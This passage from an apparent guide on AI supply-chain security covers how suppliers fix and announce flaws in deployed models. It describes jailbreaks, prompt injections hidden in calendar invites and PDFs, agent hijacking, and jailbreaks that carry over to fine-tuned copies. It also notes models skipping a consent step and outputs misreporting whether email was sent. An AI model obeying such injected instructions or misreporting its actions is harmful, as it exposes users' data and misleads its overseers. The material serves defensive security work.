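*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) offers the best available evidence on whether warnings and optional safeguards work. The researchers took 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as dangerous in a public database run by the security company Protect AI, then searched GitHub for each model's exact name. Most of the threats they could match to actual use involved code that runs when a computer loads the model file.

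The researchers found 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories. Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared at least once. The most frequent was a test model supplied by Hugging Face itself, so the total includes much harmless use. The second most frequent was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. It had been downloaded more than 655,000 times and was referenced in 449 repositories. Other people had retrained it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to a safe file format.

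To see how programmers used the models, the researchers kept 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They replaced each flagged name with a marker and converted each program into a graph showing where the name went, which functions received it and which conditions controlled it. They then used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the graphs. Some programs passed the name directly to a loading function, while others passed it through a variable or another function first, or used it inside an "if" statement.

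The "if" statements in these patterns, where a safety check could have gone, only decided things like which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy. The researchers found no pattern that included a hash check or any other test of the model's origin.

They also compared each model's flagged threat with the way the program loaded it, for five common frameworks. This produced 553 places in the code where the two matched, so that a danger in the file could take effect. Of these, 533 involved code that runs on loading:

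- In 272, the programmer used a loading function that has no safeguard against such code.
- In 261, a safeguard existed, and the programmer had left it out or switched it off.

In 48 places, programmers had explicitly allowed a model's own program code to run.

These figures measure exposure, not attacks. The researchers didn't run the programs, and an automated scanner had flagged the models, so some may be harmless. Code that leaves out a safeguard can also be safe. PyTorch, one of the frameworks, made its weights-only option the default in early 2025, so a call that doesn't mention the option is protected on an up-to-date installation. The study also can't show that anyone read a warning and ignored it. The warnings appear on the model's Hugging Face page, and somebody who copied the loading code from an example may not have seen them.

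For suppliers, the split between 272 and 261 is the most useful result. Better instructions could have helped only where the loading function had a safeguard to switch on. Where it had none, only the framework's developer could add one. Nguyen and colleagues found that many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models. They suggest adding warnings and stricter defaults to those functions, so that programmers encounter them when loading a flagged model.

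A supplier should assume that most customers will run the product as it arrives, and judge its safety in that state. The guide can then concentrate on decisions that no default can make, such as which mailbox the assistant may read and who approves a payment. The default state matters most when a setting compensates for a flaw that the supplier can't fix, because a customer who skips that setting has no other protection.

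Each instruction should also come with a test, since the vLLM case shows that a setting can have no effect. An entry for an email assistant might read: "Set Email to 'Draft only'. This is the default, but check it if someone else installed the product. Then ask the assistant to email a test address. The message should stay in the drafts folder." The customer should look in the folder rather than rely on the assistant's answer, because a model's output can indicate that a message wasn't sent when it was.

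## How fixes reach a system that has already been delivered

When someone finds a way past the secure defaults, the supplier has to change a system that is already in use, possibly on machines the supplier can't reach. How quickly it can do this depends on which layer needs the change and who runs that layer.

### Kinds of fix

| Fix | What changes | Who must act | Time to prepare | How it can fail |
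|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or system prompt | The checks or standing instructions around the model | Whoever runs that layer | Hours to days | A reworded attack gets through, or an honest request doesn't |
| Serving software | Program code | The developer, then whoever runs the server | Days to weeks | Operators don't install it |
| Tool permissions | What the model can reach | Usually the operator | Minutes, once someone decides | Staff lose a function, or another tool offers the same route |
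| Further training | The weights | The developer, then everyone with a copy | Weeks | Variants of the attack still work, or other behaviour shifts |
| Replacement | The whole model | The developer, then operators, who must retest their uses | Months | The new model has weaknesses of its own |
| Withdrawal | Access to the model | The developer of a hosted model | Hours | Customers lose the service, and downloaded copies keep running |

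The times are rough estimates, and customers may take much longer to install a fix than the developer took to make it. Narrowing permissions and withdrawing a hosted model can be as quick as changing a filter, but both take something away from customers, so a supplier has reason to try the other fixes first.

A filter is useful for fixes because the developer can change it without changing the model. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after someone reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of prohibited tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that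 figure doesn't cover other techniques.

Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more attacks disguised as harmless requests, but it may also block security teams that need help debugging or installing patches.

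Changing written instructions is just as quick, but it works only if the model follows them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested such changes on agent skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. The harmful action occurred in 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill before the changes and in three afterwards. In one of the three, the model skipped a new step that required it to warn the user and wait for consent. That step needs ordinary code that won't continue until the user has agreed. In the other two, the new prohibition was in a troubleshooting section that the models never reached while doing the job, and moving it might solve the problem.

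Narrowing a system's permissions holds up better against reworded attacks. ETSI's guide gives the example of an organisation that disables its chatbot's email function after a prompt injection has abused it. The chatbot then can't send email, however the next hidden instruction is worded.

Further training changes the weights themselves. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tests packaging the change as a small add-on that an operator could install beside the original weights. Three known jailbreak methods succeeded on all 100 sampled requests without the add-on and on none with it, though attackers may find methods that work better against the patched model.

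Replacing the model lets the developer correct problems that a little extra training can't reliably remove, such as poisoned training data. It also requires every operator to do more retesting than any other kind of fix.

The bluntest fix is to withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. For those 19 days, any company with a product built on Fable 5 needed a substitute. Customers would face the same problem if a developer withdrew a model because of a flaw rather than a government order. An operator should choose its substitute in advance and test it against prompt injection, because there won't be time during an outage.

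### Hosted models and silent fixes

The developer of a hosted model can deploy fixes without customers having to do anything. For example, if a researcher finds that the model in an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the developer can add a filter that evening and switch to a retrained snapshot some weeks later. Customers are safer by the next morning, and many will never learn that there was a problem.

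In 2025, OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, within one business day. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the flaws, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they combined them with a hijacking of the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the systems that the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI doesn't say which part it changed, but these were traditional software flaws, which a programmer can repair in a day, while retraining a model that fast would be unusual.

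The testing took place in July, and OpenAI published this account on 12 September. A week later, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported another flaw, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, that could have let attackers extract data from linked Gmail accounts. OpenAI had already fixed it, and the news came from the researchers at the security company Radware who had found it.

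A fix that the vendor doesn't announce stops future attacks, but customers won't know to look for earlier ones. Vendors can announce fixes to hosted products too. Microsoft published a CVE record for EchoLeak even though it made the fix on its own servers.

Silent changes can also break an operator's own protections. If the operator's software detects refusals by looking for a certain phrase in the model's answers, it will miss refusals that a retrained model words differently.

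Developers can't sensibly announce every change, because they may adjust filters every few days and customers would soon stop reading the announcements. A workable rule is to announce a fix if customers' data may have leaked before it was applied, or if it changes the system's answers enough that an operator's tests could fail.

### Downloadable weights and their descendants

If the model behind the email assistant is also available as downloadable weights, each operator keeps using the old version until they switch to the improved one. Others may also have retrained the old model and published the results under new names.

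A fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses as well as abilities from the original. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that an attacker with access only to a published model can develop jailbreaks that also work on models fine-tuned from it. Keeping fine-tuned weights secret therefore protects a company less than it might expect if the original model is public.

Not every weakness carries over from one model to another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Of these, 151 (4.7%) worked on every model at least 90% of the time, and 215 (6.7%) worked on no model more than 10% of the time. For the remaining 88.6%, the result depended on the model or on chance. Jailbreaks that were reliable on one model carried over more often to models with the same base than to models with a different base. Operators should therefore assume that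 an advisory for a base model applies to their fine-tuned copy until their own tests show otherwise.

Developers could try to supply one patch for all the versions that customers have fine-tuned. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method for training a safety patch that works on such models. During training, the researchers exposed the patch to the series of changes a model goes through during fine-tuning. To test whether this was necessary, they also trained two patches on a single fixed state of the model. On fine-tuned versions, those two patches achieved safety rates of only 9% and 16%, and the models repeated the same few fragments of text instead of answering normally. Because a patch made for the original weights can disable a retrained copy, a developer that publishes a patch should identify the exact files it fits.

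### GitLab's AI Gateway

With a self-hosted product, the supplier releases an update and then waits for each customer to install it. GitLab offers its AI Gateway, the server that connects its platform to language models, in both hosted and self-hosted form, so a fix for the same flaw reaches the two groups of customers differently.

The flaw, CVE-2026-90970, concerns prompt templates, which are prompts with blanks that software fills in. A sandbox is supposed to limit what a template can do. According to GitLab, a user with access to its agent platform could write a configuration for a "flow" (a series of steps for an agent) that escaped this sandbox and ran commands on the gateway. The flaw scores 9.9 out of 10 for severity, rather than 10, only because an attacker needs an account.

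| Customer's setup | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|
| GitLab.com or GitLab Dedicated, both run by GitLab | Nothing |
| Own GitLab server, with a gateway hosted by GitLab | Nothing |
| Own gateway | Upgrade to 19.2.4, 19.3.2 or 19.4.1 |

GitLab's advisory lists the setups that were already protected. Without that list, an administrator with a GitLab server on the company's own premises could easily assume that it needed the update, even though the gateway was hosted by GitLab and already safe.

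GitLab also contacted customers with their own gateways before it published the advisory. This head start is valuable because attackers move quickly once a patch is public. On 10 September GitLab had fixed a different flaw, which let anyone read files on some self-hosted GitLab servers without logging in. Five days later, Heaton (2026) relayed reports in *If you self-host GitLab, patch it today* that people were already probing servers across the internet for it. The gateway flaw is harder to exploit because the attacker needs an account, but timing still matters. CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans GitLab*, a French government notice, dates GitLab's bulletin to Friday 2 October but did not appear until the following Monday, so anyone who relied on it learned of the flaw three days after the bulletin.

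Every version from 18.1.6 onwards had the flaw, but GitLab released fixes only for 19.2, 19.3 and 19.4. A company on version 18.8 therefore had to move to a new major version, which needs more testing than a small patch. The advisory lists no interim measure. Customers could presumably have reduced the danger during testing by limiting access to the agent platform to a few trusted people, since an attacker needed that access.

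That company might have kept up with updates. In February, GitLab released versions 18.6.2, 18.7.1 and 18.8.1 to fix an earlier critical flaw (Myers, 2026, *GitLab AI Gateway Critical Patch Release*). Customers with hosted gateways again did not need to act. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-1868*, that flaw also involved templates in flow definitions, affected versions from 18.1.6 and scored 9.9. Yet all three versions that fixed it are on the October list of affected versions, so the February patch either left or introduced another way to run commands on the gateway.

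### How well fixes to models hold

As the GitLab case suggests, fixes for ordinary software can also miss a variant. *P2Patch* (2026) measured how often this happens when AI writes the patch. After a patch blocked the known attack, the model that wrote it looked for another attack that still worked. Three of the models tested found such an attack in 47%, 41% and 35% of cases. The model could then revise its patch, for up to four rounds. GLM 5.2, which produced the most acceptable repairs, cost $2.43 per case on average.

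Software is still easier to repair than a model, because a programmer can find the shared cause of several variants in the code and confirm that it is gone, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a test of a new jailbreak on leading models in May 2026. The researchers disclosed the jailbreak to developers and later repeated the test on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak was much less effective on this model, but one version still worked some of the time. Four other attacks either failed or never got past the checks in front of the model. Since GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the earlier models in many ways, the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the disclosure.

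Fixes for older weaknesses are also uneven. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4's safeguards failed 79% of the time in languages with little training data. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three newer models in English and Hausa. GPT-5.1 was still 14.6 percentage points less safe in Hausa. Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 27% in both. The 2025 researchers suspect that developers trained their models on the earlier findings. Claude and Gemini no longer had the reported weakness, but they still failed most of the new tests. A supplier could therefore truthfully mark the old report as fixed and leave a customer far too confident in the model's safety.

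Repeated testing produces better results than a single repair. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's software, and others to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules or further training of the filters. OpenAI reports that, towards the end, attacks on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many alerts that would probably get an ordinary attacker banned. This protection depends on the developer monitoring accounts, so it doesn't cover models that people download and run themselves.

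Developers can also choose how broad to make a repair. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it patched some weaknesses in its filters individually. For one jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. The restructuring should hold against more variants, though Anthropic gives no figures for either approach.

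It is easy to underestimate how many honest requests a fix will block, because attacks are rare and honest requests are not. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, one of them hostile. A new filter lowers the attack success rate from 4% to 2% but wrongly refuses an extra 1% of honest requests. On average, it prevents one successful attack every 50 days and refuses about 5,000 honest requests in that time. This may be worthwhile if an attack could empty a bank account, but not if it could only spoil a summary. Customers can judge this only if the supplier publishes both the attack success rate and the rate of wrongly refused requests.

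### ETSI's provisions on updates

ETSI's standard has four provisions on security updates. The first two are requirements and the last two are recommendations.

| Provision | What developers are to do | Example in ETSI's guide |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.1-1 (shall) | Provide security updates and patches where possible, and notify operators, who must deliver them to end-users | Weekly patches for a chatbot's software packages |
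| 5.4.1-1.1 (shall) | Have mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate risks, particularly where updates are impossible | Rate limits and extra logging for an outdated chatbot |
| 5.4.1-2 (should) | Treat a major update as a new model version and repeat the security tests | Simulated attacks on a major new version |
| 5.4.1-3 (should) | Help operators evaluate and respond to model changes | A quarterly preview programme with versioned interfaces |

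A versioned interface lets operators name the version they want in each request, so they can run the old and new models side by side and compare the answers.

The provisions require fixes only "where possible", but a developer that can't fix a flaw must have a contingency plan. These provisions don't require the developer to show customers the plan, though ETSI's separate rule on unresolved threats requires it to tell operators about the weakness.

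ETSI recommends but doesn't require that developers repeat security tests after a major update, and it doesn't define "major". It does require developers to assess the security of every model they release to operators, so a replacement model needs an assessment anyway. The recommendation matters more for large changes that a developer might not count as a new model, such as a rebuilt set of filters.

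Operators must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use and tell end-users in advance when they plan to update a model. They can do neither if a hosted model changes without warning, so they need either notice from the developer or the option to stay on the old version for a while. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers offer this kind of help.

ETSI's guide also suggests compensating controls for systems that can't take an update. For a fraud detection model on an old platform, it suggests a separate section of the network and an intrusion detection system. For an older language model that depends on outdated libraries, it suggests a sandbox. In all the guide's examples, compatibility problems or a dependency on old software prevent the update. The guide gives no example of the harder case, where nobody can remove the weakness from any version and the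 control has to be permanent.

A control has to suit the attack. For example, rate limits and extra logging won't stop a hidden instruction that works on the first attempt. The operator should record which flaw each control compensates for. Otherwise a new administrator may remove an inconvenient restriction without knowing that it was the only protection against that flaw.

### Pinned versions and automatic updates

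An operator that pins a version keeps using one dated snapshot until it decides to change. The operator's test results remain a good guide to the model's behaviour, but every advisory about that snapshot also continues to apply. Automatic updates bring fixes sooner, along with whatever else the new version changes.

With a hosted model, pinning may cover less than the operator expects. The weights stay the same, but the developer can still change the filters and serving software around them. This is mostly an advantage, because quick fixes also reach pinned customers. An operator that needs complete stability should ask which layers the pin covers.

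For ordinary software, the argument for automatic updates is strong. A patch that adds a missing login check rarely affects honest users, and even a five-day delay can be dangerous, as GitLab's September flaw showed. ETSI's guide recommends automatic updates where possible, with regression tests (which check that existing functions still work), staged rollouts and a way to roll back.

These precautions are better at catching broken functions than new security weaknesses. In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the update first. Their everyday work will soon reveal a broken function, but it won't reveal a new vulnerability unless somebody attacks during the trial. Rolling back also restores the flaw that the update fixed. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", but a vulnerability in that state may have been published since it was last used. An operator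 that has to roll back should first switch off the function that an attack on the old flaw would use.

The choice is harder when the update is to a model. Suppose a new snapshot lowers the attack success rate from 4% to 1% but misreads the date on one invoice in 50. The payments department can't accept the new snapshot untested, but it also can't safely let the old one keep making payments. It can keep the old snapshot, remove its permission to pay, and have staff make the payments during the week that testing takes.

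For most operators, it is probably best to update serving software and filters automatically, pin the model, and set a deadline for testing and adopting each new snapshot. Without a deadline, operators who pin the model can easily end up never updating it. In its example of an open-access model, ETSI's guide would extend automatic updates to the weights, with tests before deployment. This suits an operator that has good automated tests for its own uses of the model. Other operators would be replacing the model at the core of their system without knowing how the new one behaves.

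Suppliers could make the choice easier by fixing old snapshots as well as the latest one. But every version they support needs its own fix and tests, so they eventually stop fixing old ones, as GitLab did with version 18 of its gateway.

### Retiring a model

When a developer retires a hosted model, requests that name the old snapshot either fail or go to a successor. A failed request is inconvenient but obvious. If the request is redirected, a model that the operator may never have tested gets the same tools and permissions as the old one. Failing is safer when the agent can send messages or spend money.

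Operators can keep running downloaded weights after the developer retires them, but nobody fixes them any more. Later advisories may not mention the old version because the developer has stopped testing it, and an operator could wrongly conclude that it is unaffected. An advisory should list such versions as "not tested". Operators that have fine-tuned a retired model need to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer base model, which they can do only if they kept the training data, and then repeat their security tests.

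A retirement notice should give both the date of the last security fix and the date the model stops running. If fixes end in March and the service runs until September, customers will spend six months using a system that seems to work normally while its known weaknesses accumulate. For some products, the law limits how early a supplier may stop providing fixes.

An operator that retires an AI system has to clean up what it leaves behind. For an email assistant, this includes access keys, connections to mailboxes and logs of correspondence. ETSI requires a developer or operator that decommissions a system to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The operator should cancel the keys first, because an attacker who finds a forgotten one can use it to read the mailbox long after the assistant has been removed.

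## Keeping advisories current and getting them to customers

An advisory describes what the supplier knew on the day it was published. The facts can change by the next day, and customers who have acted on an advisory rarely reread it. The supplier therefore has to correct its advisories as it learns more, and get the corrections to customers who think they have already dealt with the problem.

### Events that make an advisory out of date

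| Event | What the revision should record |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a new attack on an old model | The old and new attack success rates, the model snapshot and the date of the test |
| Someone gets past the fix | The versions that no longer count as fixed, and what protects customers until the next one |
| Attackers start using the flaw | The earliest known attack, how the supplier learned of it, and traces to look for |
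| The supplier finds that another version has the flaw | The full new range of versions, with the addition marked |
| A default setting changes | The old and new settings, and whether existing installations keep the old one |
| Support ends | The date of the last fix, and the flaws that will stay open |

A new attack can make an advisory wrong even if the product has not changed. The weights of a dated snapshot stay the same, but a success rate measured in November is a poor guide to how well a technique invented in December will work.

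Changes to default settings are easy to overlook because the team that makes them may never have read the advisory. Suppose an advisory describes a flaw as minor because it requires an option that is off by default. If a later release turns the option on by default, every new customer will have it on, and the advisory will be badly misleading.

Each revision of an advisory needs a date, a version number and a sentence on what changed. It should also tell customers who followed the earlier advice whether they need to do anything more, for example, "If you installed 5.3.2, you need to update again." Otherwise, they have to compare the old and new texts to find out.

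The supplier should keep earlier versions of each advisory available, because an operator investigating a leak may need to know what advice it had on a particular day.

### CSAF documents and VEX statements

A company with several hundred products can't reread every advisory each week. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format maintained by the standards consortium OASIS Open, lets software do much of this work. Version 2.0 became an OASIS standard in November 2022 and has been approved as an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025). The next version, described in OASIS Open's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), reached its second committee draft on 25 February 2026.

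A CSAF document has three main parts. The first describes the advisory, including its publisher and revision history. The second, the product tree, lists products and versions. The third lists the vulnerabilities and gives the status of each product, the available remedies and any severity scores. The 2.1 draft adds document types for withdrawn or replaced advisories, and a field for the date of the first known exploitation.

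The document reaches an administrator in four steps:

1. The supplier publishes the file on its website, where customers' software can find it.
2. The customer's software checks for new or changed files and downloads them.
3. It compares the product tree with an inventory of what the customer runs.
4. For each match, it reads the status and opens, updates or closes a task for the administrator.

A supplier can use an advisory's version number to show how much checking the customer's software has to repeat after an update. In CSAF's three-part numbering, a change from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 means that customers should compare the advisory with their inventory again, perhaps because more products are affected. A change to 1.1.0 means new information about the same products, and a change to 1.0.1 means a small correction, such as fixing a typing error.

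The status comes from a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, in which a supplier says whether a given flaw affects a given product. There are four statuses. The examples use Larkfield Summariser, the invented product from the specimen advisory, as it stood on the day Larkfield published its notice.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Attackers can't use the flaw in this product, and the supplier gives a reason | Version 4.9, whose summary page can't display images |
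| Affected | The product has the flaw, and the supplier gives an action | Versions 5.0.0 to 5.3.1 |
| Fixed | This version contains the fix | Version 5.3.2 |
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | A special build for one large customer |

A status of "not affected" saves customers the most work. Many products contained a copy of the serving library vLLM when it had its critical flaw, and any customer who searched for that name would have found them all, whether or not they included the vulnerable part. A supplier whose product leaves out that part can publish one VEX statement with the "not affected" status, and each customer's software can then dismiss the alert.

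### Bills of materials for AI

A search for vLLM helps only if the customer knows which products contain it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. For an AI product, the list has to cover more than software. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that NSA and its partners divide the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

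ETSI suggests that developers consider a machine-learning bill of materials, a record of a model and its dependencies with their versions and licences. Its guide recommends that the small organisation with an open-access model publish a signed bill in a standard format such as CycloneDX. Larkfield's bill might list version 5.3.2 of the application, the serving library, filter 3.2, the model snapshot of 20 October with its hash, the base model that Larkfield retrained, and the datasets it used.

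The dataset entries in a bill of materials become useful when someone discovers that an attacker poisoned a public source. If the attacker controlled a website from 4 to 9 June, only models trained on copies collected on those days are at risk. ETSI recommends that developers record the address and the date and time of collection for public training data so that they can check this. They can't do so if the bill lists only "web data".

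Even for ordinary software, matching advisories to products often fails because organisations name the same product differently. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports that participants at an October 2025 workshop described the "affected" field as perhaps the most important part of a CVE record and the most misunderstood. More than 85% of the organisations that assign CVE numbers supplied full severity scores and weakness classes, but they were slower to add standard software identifiers.

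The two kinds of identifier in use are CPE names, which suit commercial products, and package URLs (PURLs), which suit open-source packages. The PURL specification has a type for models on Hugging Face, so weights published there can have a standard name. In a CVE record, a PURL cannot include the version, which goes in a separate field. At a later CVE Program event, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended putting the PURLs of original open-source components into bills of materials and searching for those directly.

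### Where matching fails for AI

OASIS Open's definitions are broad enough to cover AI. A product can be any named deliverable, including a service, so a hosted model qualifies. The definition of a vulnerability, like the CVE Program's, includes violations of an implicit security policy. The names and statuses are harder to apply to AI.

An inventory may list a hosted model under an alias, such as "latest", that refers to different snapshots over time. If the entry dates from September and an advisory covers only the October snapshot, software can't determine from the entry whether the advisory applies. The operator should record the snapshot used for each request, which some interfaces return with the response. These records also allow the operator to check past exposure after the alias has changed.

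A product's base model may be missing from the list. A company might sell a legal assistant built on "our own model" that is really a retrained version of another developer's model. When that developer publishes an advisory, the customer's software finds no match and raises no alarm, even though many attacks on a base model also work on models derived from it. If the company keeps the base model secret for commercial reasons, it should track the original developer's advisories itself and issue its own notice, under its own identifier, whenever one applies to its product.

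The statuses fit worst of all, because they describe a flaw as either present or absent. If a new snapshot lowers the success rate of an injection from 4% to 1%, no status is accurate. "Fixed" would lead the customer's software to close the task while attacks still succeed. "Affected" is safer because it keeps the task open, but it doesn't show that anything improved, so the supplier can list the new snapshot as a mitigation and put both rates in the notes, where a person can read them.

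Suppliers should be similarly careful with the status "not affected", reserving it for products in which the attack has no route, such as a text-only assistant when the attack uses images. A software supplier can point to a structural reason, such as a missing component, but for a model the only evidence may be that 200 attacks failed, and a differently worded attack might still succeed.

A status can also depend on the customer's settings. Larkfield's filter roughly halves the number of successful attacks, but a single "affected" status covers customers whether they have the filter on or off.

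The CSAF 2.1 draft would let organisations define extensions. An AI extension could hold the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, so software could raise an alert above a limit the customer chooses. No such extension seems to exist yet.

### Three revisions of the specimen advisory

Larkfield published its two notices on 17 November 2026, both as version 1.0.0. LS-2026-014 covered the summary page that could leak document text, and LS-T-03 covered the model's tendency to obey instructions inside documents. Suppose the following happened over the next three weeks.

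| Revision | Earlier entry | New entry | If you have already acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-2026-014, version 1.1.0, 24 November | Exploitation: a search of the hosted service found no suspicious image addresses. | A customer found two in summaries that its installed package made on 10 November. A second search of the hosted service found none. | "Search summaries saved before you updated. The update does not undo a leak." |
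| LS-2026-014, version 2.0.0, 1 December | Fix: version 5.3.2 no longer loads outside images. | Version 5.3.2 still loads outside images used as page backgrounds. Version 5.3.3 blocks them. The hosted service was exposed until 30 November. | "Update again. Until then, turn off 'Show external images'." |
| LS-T-03, version 1.1.0, 4 December | Filter on: attacks succeeded in 3 of 200 scenarios after one attempt and in 44 after up to 100. | With a new attack on the same snapshot and filter: 14 scenarios (7%) after one attempt and 98 (49%) after up to 100. | "If you allowed the assistant to send email because of the earlier figures, switch it back to drafts." |

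The November revision is urgent, but it does not change any product's status. Customer software that checks only for status changes would show nothing new, so it needs a separate alert for exploitation. The attack also happened a week before the advisory came out, so even customers who updated on the first day have to search their records.

On 1 December, the status of version 5.3.2 changes from "fixed" back to "affected", and software that had closed the task should reopen it. Customers of the hosted service have nothing to install, but those who reviewed their summaries up to 12 November now have another 18 days of summaries to check.

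Larkfield could instead have published the background-image flaw separately, with its own number, as GitLab did when it found another way to run commands on its gateway. That makes sense when the second flaw has a different cause. But Larkfield wrongly stated in the original notice that outside images would no longer load. Even if it assigned a new number, it would need to correct that notice, because some customers will only look up the first number.

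The December revision of LS-T-03 shows the weakness of the statuses. The status stayed "affected" even though the success rate for a single attempt more than quadrupled. Only a person who reads the figures would know to change the email setting.

### Telling end-users

The administrator who receives these revisions is rarely the person who opens the summaries. Two requirements in the ETSI standard cover what operators must tell end-users.

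Under provision 5.3.1-2.2, operators must proactively inform end-users of any security-relevant update and explain it clearly and accessibly. ETSI's guide gives the example of a recruitment chatbot that stops accepting Word documents and takes only PDFs, to block certain attacks. The operator should tell staff what changed, why, and how it affects the features they use. Otherwise, someone whose upload fails may email the file to a colleague or paste the text into another chatbot.

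Provision 5.2.3-4 requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model. The standard sets no notice period, but the guide suggests at least a month's notice and a month in which users can test the new version. For the chatbot, the notice would describe changes in the languages it supports or the way it responds. For the fraud detection system, customers would also get a test copy to evaluate before they switch.

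A month's notice is too long if attackers are already using a flaw in the old model. But the provision covers only model updates, so an operator can switch off a function or tighten a filter the same day, explain the change under 5.3.1-2.2, and then give proper notice of the replacement model. If the old model is too dangerous to keep running in the meantime, even an hour's notice would satisfy the wording of the standard.

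Both duties fall on operators, who can't meet them unless the developer tells them about its own changes in time. An operator should therefore ask for advance notice in its contract with the developer.

### Channels

ETSI's guide mentions emails to customers, changelogs, mailing lists, community forums and dedicated update pages. Customers don't have to look for an email, but it often goes to whoever signed the contract. A changelog is complete, though few people read it daily. Suppliers should ask each customer for a security contact and send urgent notices to that contact, with a CSAF file for the customer's software to read.

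A security channel also has to carry only security news. ETSI's examples of security-relevant updates include better protection against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes confidently. Most customers would consider that a product improvement. If half the messages on a security list are like this, people will stop opening them.

Public agencies and platforms pass advisories on to a wider audience. CISA publishes a CSAF file alongside every new advisory for industrial control systems. GitHub reviews advisories for open-source packages and uses them in Dependabot, which alerts developers when their project depends on a vulnerable package. Dependabot can cover vLLM because it is a Python package, but it would probably not alert developers to a weakness in a set of model weights, which isn't part of any package.

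Where a supplier first publishes can affect how soon those alerts go out. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, studied 468 advisories whose fixes showed signs of a coding agent's involvement. These advisories waited an average of 22 days for GitHub's review, compared with 35 days for advisories published between July 2022 and August 2025. About eight of the 13 days' difference was associated with where the advisories were first published. Of the recent group, 82.5% were linked to a notice in the project's own GitHub repository, compared with 44.3% of the older group. The rest appeared first in the National Vulnerability Database. The study doesn't prove that publishing in the repository first shortened the wait, but a supplier of open-source software loses nothing by doing so.

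### When one attack works on many developers' models

Suppose a researcher discovers a way to hide instructions in PDF files that models from five developers will follow. The first developer adds a filter within a day and publishes a description of the attack. The second has released its model's weights and can't update the copies. The third is still trying to reproduce the attack, and the other two never received a report. The first developer's customers are well informed, but the other developers' customers are in more danger than before because the attack is now public.

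To report a flaw to several developers, a researcher has to find and fill in a different form for each one. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, with forms of seven to 53 fields. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting options existed. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a flaw reported to one developer may stay unknown to the rest.

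FLARE-AI, the group's proposal, is a single open-source form with eight steps. The reporter first answers questions that classify the flaw, and the answers determine which fields appear later. A report has 17 to 30 fields, but only six are required. This is a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted enough detail to act on.

The form then produces a standardised report that software can read. Reporters can download it and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI deliver it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases at once. Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, among others, and with coordinators such as CERT, the vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

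Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and revised the design in response. Security researchers also used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. Such trials show whether people can complete the form and where they get stuck, but finding out whether developers fix flaws sooner would require following real reports from submission to repair.

Once every developer has the report, they still need to agree on a publication date, and the slowest will want more time than the fastest. A fixed deadline is reasonable for a flaw that all of them can fix. If none of them can fully block a technique, each should soon publish its own notice with its own test results.

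Customers who use several models would also benefit from a common reference number, since a technique that affects every model is unlikely to get a CVE identifier. AVID's database of AI failures could supply one, but its catalogue of vulnerabilities is out of date. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports 40 entries on AVID's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. AVID's more recent reports would be a better place to start.

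### More reports, and whether they mean more risk

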